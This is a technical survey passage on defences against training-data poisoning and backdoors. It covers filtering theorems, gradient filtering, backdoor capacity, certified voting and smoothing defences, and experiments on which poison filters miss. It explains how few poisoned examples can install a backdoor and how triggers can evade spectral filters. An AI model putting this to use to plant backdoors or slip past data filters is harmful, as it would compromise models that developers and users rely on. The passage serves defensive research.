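A larger R puts a tighter limit on how many clean points the filter can remove, but weakens the control over polynomials. The following table applies the two guarantees to the running example with t = 0.01, ignoring the sample-size requirement and assuming that the filter removes all 500 poisoned points. For each R, it gives the maximum number of clean points the filter could remove and the largest average size a polynomial can have on clean inputs and still be covered.

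| R | Clean points lost, at most | Average size of a covered polynomial, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 0.00125 |
| 10 | 111 | 0.00025 |
| 50 | 61 | 0.00005 |

For R = 10, for example, the number of clean points lost, c, satisfies c ≤ (500 + c)/10 + 50, so c is at most 111 rather than 600. But q must be five times smaller on clean inputs. Since q shrinks only as the square root of the squared approximation error, that error must be 25 times smaller. For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, the known bound on the required degree then grows by a factor of 625, and the running time is exponential in the degree.

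Under bounded contamination, filtering does not help the defender in the worst case, because an attacker can always choose poison that the filter leaves in place. The bound is then 2ε for any R.

### When a coin toss beats any fixed answer

No method that outputs a fixed classifier can guarantee an error below 2ε in general. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 clean inputs are identical and share one label, which could be +1 or −1. The attacker replaces 500 of them with copies that carry the opposite label. The data then contain 500 copies with each label, whichever label was true. Whichever label the classifier gives this input, it is wrong on 10% of clean inputs, or 2ε, if the true label is the other one.

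A classifier that tosses a coin on this input is wrong only 5% of the time in either case. Blanc's *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves that randomized classifiers can reach an error of ε + κ when the defender knows the distribution of inputs, and 3ε/2 + κ when they don't. Trustworthy unlabelled data, which usually serve only to save labelling costs, therefore improve the best possible accuracy.

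Blanc's method for reaching ε + κ isn't efficient, but the 2026 paper by Klivans and colleagues gives an efficient version. Both methods are based on the share of the data that an attacker would have had to replace if a given candidate function c were the truth. They look for a randomized classifier whose error against each candidate is no greater than that candidate's share. The share for the true function is at most ε, so the classifier's error against it is at most about ε. In the example, the attacker would have had to make 500 replacements, or 5%, whichever label was correct, and the coin toss has an error of 5% against both.

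The efficient version builds a sequence of classifiers and picks one at random. It avoids an exhaustive search by running a new, weighted filter in every round, since a single run of the 2025 filter doesn't control the polynomials tightly enough. For a halfspace with Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, the efficient version's running time grows roughly as d^(1/κ²), compared with d^(1/κ⁸) for the 2025 algorithm. With d = 500 and κ = 0.1, d^(1/κ²) is still about 500¹⁰⁰, ignoring constants.

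### When poison outnumbers the clean data

The 2025 paper by Klivans and colleagues also covers heavy contamination, in which the attacker can add points up to a fixed multiple of the number of clean points but can't remove any. Let Q be the total number of points divided by the number of clean points. With 10,000 clean and 10,000 poisoned points, Q = 2 and ε = 0.5. No mean estimator can guarantee anything at that level, but a weaker kind of guarantee is possible with labels and a clean reference sample.

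The bound on the error is Q × opt + κ, where opt is the lowest error rate that any function in the class achieves on the whole contaminated dataset. If the best function, g, makes 600 mistakes on the 20,000 points, opt is 3% and the bound is 6% plus κ. If all 600 mistakes are on poisoned points, g is right about every clean point. But the mistakes could also all be on clean points, if the attacker labelled all the poison to agree with g. In that case, g is wrong on 6% of the 10,000 clean points. A learner can't determine which half of the data is clean, so its guarantee has to allow for the worse case.

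An extreme attack shows that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The attacker copies every clean input and gives the copy the opposite label. The data would look the same if all the true labels were reversed, so they contain no information about the true labels. If the class contains every possible function, any fixed classifier the learner outputs is wrong on every input for some true function consistent with the data. Here opt is 50% and Q × opt is 100%, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. For narrower classes that contain some function and its opposite, the paper proves only that no learner can guarantee an error below half of Q × opt.

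The filter has to be much more selective in this setting. The algorithm sets R = 2Q/κ, which is 40 for Q = 2 and κ = 0.1, so at most one removed point in 40 is clean, apart from the slack. The algorithm also needs a stronger approximation, with one polynomial above f at every input and another below it. The gap between these sandwiching polynomials is never negative and is small on clean inputs, so the filter keeps the sum of this gap small over the filtered data. Both polynomials are therefore close to f on most of the remaining points, including the poisoned ones.

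The paper uses monotone functions, whose output never falls when a coordinate rises, to show that ordinary approximation isn't enough. Suppose the true function is the constant +1, and the attacker adds as many random inputs as there are clean ones, all labelled −1. Monotonicity restricts the labels of two inputs only if one is at least as large as the other in every coordinate. With 100 coordinates of ±1 and 20,000 random points, the chance that any such pair exists is below 1 in 7,000. Some monotone function therefore almost certainly fits the whole dataset perfectly, which makes opt zero. A successful learner would need an error near zero, but the data would look the same if the true function were −1 and the added inputs were labelled +1. Avoiding this takes a number of samples exponential in the number of coordinates, d, whereas under bounded contamination the exponent grows only as √d.

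### Filtering gradients

A filter can also be built into training. SEVER (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) trains a model on all the data and then computes each example's gradient, the vector of rates at which the loss on that example changes with each parameter. It applies a spectral filter to these gradients, retrains on the remaining examples and repeats until the filter removes nothing.

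Rohatgi and Syrgkanis explain why this works. Training stops where the average gradient over the current data is close to zero. If the filter then finds no excess variance, the certificate lemma implies that the average gradient over the clean data is also close to zero. The model is therefore nearly at a critical point of the clean loss, so no small change to its parameters would reduce that loss quickly. Poison may remain, but its gradients can't move the parameters far in any one direction.

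The theorem assumes that the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, at every setting of the parameters the model could reach. It also assumes that their sample average is within σ√ε of the true average. With probability at least 9/10, the slope of the true loss at the final model is then at most of order σ√ε, plus whatever error the training procedure leaves. What this implies for the loss depends on its shape:

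- If the loss is convex and the parameters lie within a ball of radius r, the final loss exceeds the minimum by at most order σr√ε.
- If the loss is strongly convex, with curvature at least ξ in every direction, the excess is of order εσ²/ξ.
- If the loss isn't convex, as with a neural network, the theorem guarantees only a near-critical point, which may have a high loss.

For σ = 1, ε = 0.05 and r = 10, the convex bound has a scale of 2.2. This bound is useless for logistic regression, because a model that ignores its input and gives both labels equal odds has a loss of only 0.69. With strong convexity and ξ = 1, the scale is 0.05, which is informative.

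For the hinge and logistic losses, both common in classification, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a bound with an excess of order ε^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. They assume that the inputs have bounded second moments and that not too many lie near any one hyperplane. The hinge loss is never smaller than the error rate, so the hinge-loss bound also bounds test error, but ε^(1/4) is 0.47 at ε = 0.05.

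SEVER did much better than that in practice. The SEVER paper tests a simpler version, which removes a fixed share of examples in each round, on a spam dataset with the attacks of Koh and colleagues. With 1% poison, its error never exceeded 7.4%, compared with 3% on clean data. The other defences' worst errors were between 13.4% and 20.5%. With 3% poison, some attacks raised SEVER's error to as much as 13.5%. The model already classified part of the poison correctly, so those examples had zero gradient and the filter missed them until it had removed other poisoned points and the model had changed. A third round of filtering brought the error on these attacks down to at most 7.4%.

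SEVER's guarantee does not rule out a backdoor. A network that has fully learned its poisoned examples has almost no gradient on them, so SEVER, which removes examples with unusual gradients, may keep them. If the network's loss on ordinary inputs is also close to zero, it is nearly a critical point of the clean loss and therefore satisfies the guarantee.

The method in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) instead intervenes at every training step, replacing the average gradient with a robust estimate of the mean gradient. It never produces a permanently cleaned dataset. The analysis assumes Huber's contamination model and a strongly convex loss, for which a step with an accurate gradient shrinks the parameters' distance from their best values by a constant factor. This shrinkage limits how much errors in the estimated gradient can accumulate.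 If each step halves the distance and the gradient error adds 0.2, a starting distance of 10 falls to 5.2, then 2.8, and settles near 0.4.

For linear and logistic regression with p parameters, the final distance is of order √(ε log p) when the sample is large. With p = 500 and ε = 0.05, √(ε log p) is 0.56. The theorem for linear regression also requires inputs with bounded eighth moments, noise with bounded fourth moments, and ε below a limit that shrinks as log p grows. The factor log p comes from the choice of mean estimator. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) combines the same estimator with faster optimization methods, again for strongly convex losses.

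### Filtering only the inputs of a regression

Linear regression can also use a single filter before training, much like the polynomial method. Statisticians have long used loss functions that limit the influence of a wrong response. The Huber loss, for example, grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones. It does not protect against a point with an extreme input, which can tilt the fitted line.

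In *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021) filter the training examples using only their inputs (covariates), not their responses. Once the covariance of the remaining inputs is close to the identity, they minimise the Huber loss. The filter handles extreme inputs and the loss handles false responses, so the method allows for an attacker who alters both.

The bound limits the distance between the fitted and true coefficients. It has one term that shrinks as the sample grows and a contamination term that depends on what the defender knows about the inputs. The symbol σ denotes the scale of the noise in the responses.

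| Assumption about the clean inputs | Contamination term, up to a constant | Value at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with identity covariance | σε√log(1/ε) | 0.09σ |
| Identity covariance and bounded fourth moments | σε^(3/4) | 0.11σ |
| Unknown covariance, with variance between ½ and 2 in every direction | σ√ε | 0.22σ |

These rates are better than those of the general gradient methods, but they require the true relationship to be linear and the noise to be independent of the inputs. Pensia and colleagues cite evidence that, when the covariance is unknown, no efficient algorithm can do much better than √ε unless the sample size is on the order of p².

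### What an average leaves out

All of these results depend on conditions that a defender of a large neural network may be unable to meet. The polynomial filter needs clean, representative inputs for its reference sample. If that sample lacks a legitimate kind of input, the filter may treat training examples of that kind as an excess and remove them. Klivans and colleagues list removing the need for samples from the target distribution as an open problem. Some assumption about the inputs seems necessary, since there is strong evidence that even halfspaces are computationally hard to learn from noisy labels when the inputs can follow any distribution.

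The bound also applies only to the classifier in the proof, a polynomial with a cut-off. It does not cover a neural network trained on the same filtered data, because the remaining poison may affect the network in ways that it cannot affect a low-degree polynomial.

Even where every condition holds, the bound applies only to the average error over clean inputs. Suppose 990 of the 10,000 clean examples are emails in a minority language, all legitimate, and the attacker relabels 500 of them as spam. The inputs haven't changed, so a filter that examines only inputs can't detect the attack. With 500 of these emails now labeled spam and 490 labeled legitimate, a classifier that treats the language as a separate group and follows the majority label will reject every legitimate email written in it. If it classifies everything else correctly, its error is 9.9%, within the 2ε bound of 10%.

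If a kind of input makes up a share s of the clean distribution, an average error of 2ε guarantees only that the error on that kind is at most 2ε/s. At ε = 0.05, that limit is 20% for a kind that makes up half of all inputs, and there is no limit for one that makes up a tenth or less. To guarantee an error of at most 10% on a kind that makes up 1% of inputs, 2ε would have to be at most 0.1%, so the attacker could control no more than 5 points in 10,000.

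Bounds on the average loss also allow high loss on rare inputs. If the loss is 5 on 1% of inputs and minimal on the rest, the average rises by about 0.05, the scale of SEVER's bound in the strongly convex example. Inputs that carry a backdoor trigger may be far rarer than 1% of the clean distribution, or absent from it, in which case the loss on them has little or no effect on the average.

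## What theorems promise about backdoors when some poison remains

Bounds on average error tighten as ε shrinks, because a few poisoned examples can cause only a few mistakes on clean inputs. A small ε doesn't limit backdoors in the same way, because a backdoored model makes its mistakes on triggered inputs, which may never occur in clean data. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on how flexible the model is, and more clean data may not help the defender.

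### Patches and spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove this for classification with two labels. They model a trigger as a patch function, which turns an input x into a triggered version, patch(x), without changing its true label. A spam email with a small mark added, for instance, is still spam. The attacker knows the clean distribution and the true classifier, and chooses a patch and a target label t. The attacker then draws m random examples whose true label is not t, patches them, labels them t and adds them to the training data. The learner picks a classifier with the fewest training mistakes from a fixed class that contains the true classifier. The attack succeeds if two conditions hold:

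- some classifier in the class fits all the training data, clean and poisoned, without error;
- however many clean examples there are, the learned classifier very probably gives the label t to at least a 1 − β share of the triggered inputs whose true label is not t.

With enough clean examples, the learned classifier is also accurate on ordinary inputs.

Whether such an attack exists depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorization capacity. This is the largest number of separate sets of inputs the class can label in every possible combination while agreeing with the true classifier on clean data with probability 1. Clean data therefore almost never fall in these sets. The capacity is at most the class's VC dimension V, the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way.

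If the class can memorize even one set of triggered inputs in this way, a backdoor attack exists. The attack needs on the order of (V + log(1/p))/β poisoned examples, where p is the chance that it fails altogether. This number doesn't depend on how many clean examples there are. If the capacity is at least K, an attacker can install K backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label.

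### A trigger in an unused coordinate

Suppose inputs have 500 coordinates, and in clean data all but the first 50 are always zero. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and outputs the sign of that sum. The attacker's trigger sets coordinate 51 to 1.

The weight on that coordinate doesn't affect predictions on clean inputs, because the coordinate is always zero there. If the weighted sum over the first 50 coordinates lies between −R and R, a weight of 2R on coordinate 51 makes the classifier label every triggered input positive. Each of the 450 unused coordinates could serve as a separate trigger, so the memorization capacity is at least 450.

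For V = 500 and β = 0.05, the general formula gives about 10,000 poisoned examples, ignoring constants and the log term, but this attack needs far fewer. If there is enough clean data to fix the first 50 weights up to scale, only the weight on coordinate 51 is left to learn. To fit the poison, this weight must outweigh the most negative score that the first 50 weights give to any of the m poisoned examples. The backdoor can then fail on a new triggered input only if that input's score is more negative than all m of those scores. This has probability at most 1/(m + 1), because all m + 1 inputs come from the same distribution.

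Nineteen poisoned examples therefore give an expected attack success rate of at least 95%, whether there are 10,000 clean examples or 10 million. In the larger dataset, they make up only 0.0002% of the data, so the contamination terms in the bounds on means are almost zero. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments with language models.

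A filter with a variance cap of 2 would not remove these 19 examples. Among 10,000 points, they raise the variance along coordinate 51 from zero to 0.002, and the variance would stay within the cap even if the trigger were 32 times larger. A defender who knew that clean data never use coordinate 51 could delete that coordinate. But the attacker doesn't have to pick a coordinate or know which ones the data use. Manoj and Blum show that a random direction works as a trigger with high probability if there are enough unused dimensions and the two classes are separated by a margin.

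A learner can sometimes remove this spare capacity. Suppose every clean input lies at least a distance γ from the boundary, so that a weight vector of length 1/γ gives every clean example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A trigger that moves inputs by at most γ must raise some scores from −1 or below to +1 or above, which requires a weight vector of length at least 2/γ. If the learner limits the length to 1/γ, no allowed classifier can fit a large enough set of clean and poisoned examples, and the defender can treat this failure as a warning.

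### When there is no room for a backdoor

Manoj and Blum also prove the converse: if the memorization capacity for triggered inputs is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success. Their example again uses linear classifiers with boundaries through the origin, but this time the clean data fill a convex region, such as a ball, and triggered inputs must stay inside it. Any two different classifiers of this kind disagree on a wedge of the region, and clean data sometimes fall in that wedge. A classifier that agrees with the true one on clean data with probability 1 therefore agrees with it everywhere in the region, including on triggered inputs.

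Clean data that cover every possible input don't always prevent an attack. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label changes twice along that line, and the learner's class allows ten changes. A classifier then has eight spare changes, and isolating a single point to flip its label takes two, so the capacity is at least four. Neural networks have a lot of this freedom and can often fit even random labels.

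The impossibility result also rules out only attacks that work no matter how many clean examples there are. Suppose triggered inputs make up 0.01% of the clean distribution. A classifier that gets them all wrong has a small but positive error on clean data, so this set doesn't count towards memorization capacity. But a sample of 10,000 clean examples has a 37% chance of containing no triggered inputs, and then a flexible enough classifier could learn the backdoor and still fit all the training data.

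### What links filtering to robust learning

The rest of Manoj and Blum's theory assumes that the defender knows every patch the attacker might use. They replace ordinary error with a robust loss, which counts an example as a mistake if the classifier mislabels it with at least one allowed patch or with no patch. If a classifier's robust loss on fresh inputs is 1%, no allowed patch can fool it on more than 1% of them.

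They define two tasks in terms of this loss. Robust generalization means producing a classifier with low robust loss on fresh inputs. Backdoor filtering means returning a subset of the training data on which minimizing the robust loss produces such a classifier. This definition sets no limit on the number of poisoned examples left in the subset.

One theorem gives conditions under which training on filtered data produces a robust classifier. The filter must keep at least a 1 − κ share of the clean points, where κ is the target loss, and some classifier must have a robust loss of order κ on the data that remain. Minimizing the robust loss on those data then gives a classifier whose robust loss on fresh inputs is also of order κ. The theorem allows ε up to 1/3 and κ up to 0.1, and it requires enough clean examples for the robust loss on the sample to reflect the loss on fresh inputs.

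The requirement to keep nearly all the clean data is hard to meet. With 9,500 clean points and κ = 0.01, the filter may remove at most 95 of them. The textbook's randomized filter may remove 500 in expectation. With probability 2/3 it removes at most 1,500, but that limit is 16% of the clean points, more than any κ the theorem allows.

The converse theorem turns a robust learner into a filter. It allows ε up to 1/6 and needs a learner that copes with twice that share of poison. The filter works as follows:

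1. Minimize the robust loss on the whole training set. If the result is at most a constant times κ, return the set unchanged.
2. Otherwise, split the data at random into two halves and run the robust learner on each.
3. Use each of the two classifiers to label the other half, and remove every example whose given label it disagrees with.

A robust classifier ignores the trigger, so it disagrees with the attacker's labels. Splitting the data in half ensures that each classifier labels only examples it was not trained on. The random split usually spreads the poison fairly evenly, so neither half is likely to contain more than the learner can handle. For 9,500 clean points, 500 poisoned points and κ = 0.01, the proof shows that, with high probability, at most 30 poisoned points remain and at most 200 clean points are removed.

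But the filter may stop at step 1. The true classifier's robust loss on these data is 5%, because it classifies every clean point correctly under every patch and every poisoned point incorrectly. If the unspecified constant in step 1 is 5 or more, the filter returns all 500 poisoned points, and this outcome still satisfies the theorem.

Minimizing the robust loss already limits the damage, so the theorem isn't flawed in this respect. The classifier that minimizes it makes at most 500 robust mistakes on the 10,000 points, since the true classifier makes 500. Even if all of its mistakes are on clean points, its robust loss on them is at most 500/9,500, or 5.3%. If half of the clean inputs have a label other than the target, the attack success rate is at most about 10.5%, apart from sampling error. This bound doesn't require a filter. Ordinary training has no such protection. In the linear example,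 19 randomly chosen poisoned examples were enough for a success rate of 95%, so a filter that left 30 could still leave a working backdoor.

The paper's abstract calls filtering and robust generalization "nearly equivalent" and concludes that designing algorithms to identify poisoned examples is necessary and sufficient for robust learning. The theorems show only that if either task is solvable under the stated conditions, so is the other, at a somewhat different contamination limit. They don't show that every robust learner must itself detect poison, or that removing most of the poison makes ordinary training safe.

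The conditions are also hard to meet for large networks. Manoj and Blum note that minimizing the robust loss may be computationally intractable, and that their sample-size arguments don't automatically cover deep learning. In a trial on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they approximated this minimization with adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it. The robust loss on the training data rose with the share of poison, and networks with a low training loss also had a low robust loss on test images. The trigger was a faint X in one corner, within the range of pixel changes covered in training. A hat pasted onto a photograph, like the trigger Khaddaj and colleagues used, would fall outside that range.

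### Outvoting a few poisoned examples

Another family of guarantees needs neither a list of possible triggers nor any assumption about the clean distribution. It limits the number of training examples that can affect a prediction, so some poison can remain. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give a simple version:

1. Assign each training example to one of B partitions, using a hash function that depends only on that example.
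2. Train a separate classifier on each partition, with a procedure that always gives the same result on the same data.
3. Let the B classifiers vote on each test input, and answer with the most popular label.

Adding or removing one training example changes only one partition, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 31 of 50 classifiers label an image "ship", 12 label it "plane" and the other seven are split among other labels. Each poisoned example can at most turn one vote for "ship" into a vote for "plane". After nine changes, "ship" still leads by 22 to 21. A tenth would put "plane" ahead, so the certified size is nine.

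In general, the certified size is half the winner's lead, rounded down. If ties go to the runner-up, the defender first subtracts one from the lead. The defender can calculate the certified size from the votes of an ensemble trained on poisoned data. If the poisoning made no more changes than the certified size, an ensemble trained on the clean data would have given the same answer.

Levine and Feizi report the median certified size, the attack size at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

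| Dataset | Training images | Classifiers | Accuracy without attack | Median certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more classifiers raises the highest possible certificate, which is half the number of classifiers, but each classifier then has less training data and makes more mistakes. A classifier can learn a good deal from 20 MNIST digits, but 200 CIFAR-10 photographs are too few, and the certified size falls.

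These sizes count additions and removals. Replacing an image counts as two changes, so a certified size of nine covers only four replacements. The medians also allow the attacker to choose different poison for each test image, although a real attacker has to poison one training set for all of them. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) calculates how many predictions can fail together under one shared poisoning budget. It applies the method to language models by treating each choice of the next token as a classification.

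Later work has increased the certified sizes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several classifiers according to a fixed pattern. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi doubled the certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB, with no loss of accuracy, by using data augmentation to help each classifier learn more from its partition.

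Label changes are easier to withstand than arbitrary ones. When only the labels may be poisoned, Levine and Feizi's classifiers can all learn from the full set of unlabelled images, and the median certified size on CIFAR-10 rises to 392 changed labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also accounts for how many changed labels each classifier can withstand, and solves a knapsack problem to find the fewest label changes that could change the result. In the ship example, the attacker has to change ten votes. If changing each vote took three changed labels, the certified size would rise from 9 to 29.

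Wang and colleagues conjecture that no such defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N, where n is the number of clean examples the most data-efficient learner needs to predict an input accurately. At that level, a random sample of n examples contains about one poisoned example on average. They prove the conjecture for several simple problems, including one in which each class is a Gaussian cloud. If it holds more generally, a defence could tolerate the running example's 500 poisoned points among 10,000 only if the task can be learned from about 20 examples, ignoring constants. Partition voting comes within a constant factor of the limit if the conjecture is true and its classifiers are as data-efficient as possible.

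### Triggers at test time

A vote certificate also applies to a triggered image. If the certified size on that image is at least the number of poisoned examples, the ensemble gives it the same label that a cleanly trained ensemble would. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this stops the backdoor only if the trigger does not already fool a model trained without any poison. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that a tennis ball pasted onto an ImageNet photograph can fool such a model.

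Randomized smoothing can remove this condition for small triggers. The defender trains many models on copies of the training data with random noise added, adds noise to the test input too, and takes the models' most frequent answer. The proof bounds how much an attacker can change the distribution of answers.

Suppose each model trains on 100 examples drawn at random, with replacement, from 10,000, and the attacker has altered 50 of those 10,000. About 39.4% of the training sets contain an altered example, so the attack can lower one label's share of the vote and raise another's by at most 39.4 percentage points each. If 90% of the models give one label and 10% give another, the lead of 80 points is just larger than 2 × 39.4, so the attack can't have changed the answer. With 51 altered examples, the same lead would be too small to guarantee this.

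Noise helps if the attacker can alter each example only slightly, because it makes the altered and original versions hard to tell apart. Suppose the noise's standard deviation in each coordinate equals the largest allowed alteration. The total variation distance between samples that differ in one altered example is then 0.38 instead of 1. If the votes stay at 90% and 10%, the certificate covers 150 altered examples.

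*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) generalizes this calculation using f-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions that includes total variation. The method combines bounds for the random sampling, the noise on inputs and labels, and the noise on the test input, so it can certify a prediction against an attacker who alters a limited number of training examples by a limited amount and adds a trigger of limited size.

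On a version of MNIST with only the digits 1 and 7, a method that combined noise with subsampling had a certified accuracy above 45% when the attacker could alter 2% of the training images. An earlier method that added noise without subsampling had a certified accuracy of zero when the attacker could alter just 0.5%. The altered images and the triggered test image could each differ from the originals by a Euclidean distance of 1, about the same as turning one pixel from black to white. The 45% guarantee is weak, because a model that always answered "1" would be right on about half of the test images under any attack. The combined method also required training 10,000 models.

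*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) obtains similar guarantees from differential privacy, which limits how much changing a few records can change a procedure's output probabilities. One of its theorems covers partition voting with noise added at test time. With 50 classifiers and five changed examples, the attacker can affect at most 10% of the classifiers. If the noise limits the trigger's effect on the others to 20 percentage points, the combined effect is at most 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 points. A lead of more than 56 points then guarantees the same answer as on the clean image with clean training data.

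In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) calculate bounds on all the parameter values that a given training procedure could reach under the allowed changes to the data. They then check whether any of those values would change a prediction. This method avoids training an ensemble.

### Adding a filter to a certificate

A filter could in principle make these certificates more useful. If a theorem guaranteed that at most k poisoned examples remained after filtering, the defender could train a voting ensemble on the filtered data. Every prediction with a certified size of at least k would then match the prediction of an ensemble trained only on the clean points that the filter kept. However, the attacker can influence which clean points the filter keeps. In an earlier example, 500 poisoned points made a spectral filter remove a whole cluster of 100 clean points. An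 ensemble trained without that cluster could be wrong about it even if no poison remained.

To guarantee the answer of an ensemble trained on all the original clean data, the certificate must cover every difference between that data and the filtered training set: the poisoned points left, the clean points the filter removed and the clean points the attacker deleted. The first two add up to d, which the textbook's filter keeps at or below 1,500 with probability 2/3. In the worst case under that guarantee, the 500 deleted points would bring the total to 2,000 changes. That is twice the 1,000 that the certificate would have to cover without a filter, when the only changes are the attacker's 500 additions and 500 deletions.

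This problem disappears if the filter processes each example independently of the others, as Levine and Feizi's hash function does. One such filter is a detector trained only on trusted data, with a threshold fixed in advance. Poison can't change which clean points it keeps. If the attacker can only add examples, the filtered data are therefore what the filter would have kept without an attack, plus any poison it missed. If at most k poisoned examples remain and a prediction has a certified size of at least k, an ensemble trained on filtered clean data would make the same prediction. If that limit on the remaining poison held with probability 99%, the guarantee would hold with the same probability for all sufficiently certified inputs at once.

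Spectral filters don't meet this requirement. The mean, the direction of greatest variance and the scores all depend on the whole dataset, so one added point can change the filter's decisions about many others. If the representations come from a network trained on the contaminated data, the poison can change every vector as well.

A defender can still use a spectral filter by running it separately inside each partition. The vote certificate allows any deterministic training procedure, so it remains valid as long as the filter's random choices are fixed in advance and its representations don't depend on data from other partitions. But the certificate must cover all the poison the attacker added, including any the filters removed, so filtering can help only by increasing the winning class's lead in the vote.

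Even a filter that judged each example separately would need a proven cap on how many poisoned examples it leaves in the data, and for a task like CIFAR-10 that cap would have to be very low. With a certified size of nine, a filter facing 500 added examples would have to remove at least 491. None of the earlier theorems provides such a cap under realistic conditions. The bounds on means and on d allow all 500 to stay. Spectral separability, taken literally, allows 25 to stay even after the defender removes 950 points. The theorem for the CLIP-based defence allowed 50 to stay in the earlier example, and that figure depends on assumed error rates for the detector. Under Khaddaj and colleagues' lemma, none would stay, but the lemma requires a nearly perfect datamodel and an intractable search.

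A variance cap limits the number of poisoned points if they are all known to lie far out in one shared direction, but the attacker chooses how far out they lie. For example, among 10,000 points with clean variance 1 and a cap of 2, at most nine poisoned points can remain if each is at least 32 standard deviations from the clean mean in that direction.

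## What experiments show filters removing and leaving

None of the theorems gives a realistic upper bound on how many poisoned examples a filter leaves in the data. Experimenters can count them because they plant the poison themselves, and they can also count the clean examples the filter discards. They can then retrain the model to see whether the backdoor still works. Few studies report all of these results, which vary greatly from one attack to another.

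### Spectral filtering on CIFAR-10

In the original 2018 tests, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small coloured mark, to the 5,000 clean images of a CIFAR-10 label. They trained a network on the whole dataset and took representations from one of its last layers. Within each label, they removed the highest-scoring images in a single step, then retrained from scratch.

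The experiments tested 18 backdoors, each with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. With 250, the filter removed all the poisoned images in nine runs and all but one in another four. The remaining five runs left 7, 10, 14, 24 and 57. With 500, it removed all of them in 11 runs and never left more than 7. Before filtering, the attacks' success rates ranged from 74% to 99.9%. After filtering and retraining, none was more than 1.5 percentage points above the rate for a network trained on clean data. The run that left 57 images ended at 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for the clean network.

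The filter left the most poison where the backdoor was weakest. In seven of the 36 runs, the first network gave the attacker's label to fewer than 90% of triggered images, and six of those runs left at least 7 poisoned images. None of the other 29 runs left more than 4. This fits the paper's explanation that a network amplifies a trigger it has learned to rely on. The same method applied to raw pixels did not detect the poison.

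The paper doesn't report how many clean images the filter discarded, but the number can be estimated from the published algorithm, which removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images from every label because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose. If the defender correctly assumes 250 poisoned images, the filter removes 375 images from each of ten labels, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of those are clean, which is 7% of the clean data. With 500 poisoned images, the share is 14%. Ordinary test accuracy nevertheless stayed at 92–93%.

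Two further tests by Tran and colleagues gave similar results. With a different network architecture and 500 poisoned images, the filter left none in 13 of 18 runs and at most 23 in the others. Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" label, which increases the spread of the clean representations. The filter still removed all the poisoned images in each of the eight runs that targeted this label.

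Tran and colleagues tested methods from the robust optimization literature, which includes SEVER. These did much worse and could not reliably detect the poisoned images, although the paper gives no figures. Such methods are designed to protect test accuracy, which these backdoors don't reduce. SEVER can also miss poison that the network has fully learned.

### A trigger that the filter mostly missed

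Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, tested the same spectral filter on poisoned images that had plausible labels and no visible trigger. For each of ten pairs of ImageNet classes, they added 100 of these images to 800 clean ones in the target class. They then trained the last layer of a pretrained network to tell the two classes apart. On average, the classifier correctly labeled 98% of ordinary test images but only 44% of triggered ones, so the attack succeeded about 56% of the time.

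Saha and colleagues ran the filter on the class they knew contained the poison, and in each of ten pairs it flagged 135 of that class's 900 images. In eight pairs, all 135 were clean. In the other two, 55 and 8 were poisoned. The filter caught 63 of the 1,000 poisoned images in total, while flagging images at random would have caught about 150. The poisoned images must have tended to score lower than the clean ones.

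The experiment did not include retraining after filtering, so the final attack success rate is unknown. But in those eight pairs, filtering removed 17% of the clean images and no poisoned ones, which would have increased the share of poison in the target class from 11% to 13%.

Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of separation between poisoned and clean images in the representations. The training procedure may have contributed, because only the last layer was trained here, whereas on CIFAR-10 the whole network trained on the poisoned data and could learn to amplify the trigger. The sample was also small. The layer that feeds the classifier has 4,096 dimensions, more than four times the number of images, so the separability lemma's sample-size condition would fail if the filter used that layer.

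### When poison outnumbers the clean examples of a class

The spectral filter also failed in a test on spoken commands, for a different reason. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* compares several filters on 85,511 recordings, 5,407 of them poisoned. Unlike most studies, it reports how much poisoned and clean data the filters removed, and how often the attack still succeeded.

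The spectral filter removed 70% of the poisoned recordings and 43% of the clean ones, or about nine clean recordings for every poisoned one. The attack success rate fell only from 99.75% to 99.5%, while overall accuracy fell from 87% to 71%, so filtering left the defender worse off than doing nothing. Removing 30% of the data at random had the same effect on the attack and almost none on accuracy.

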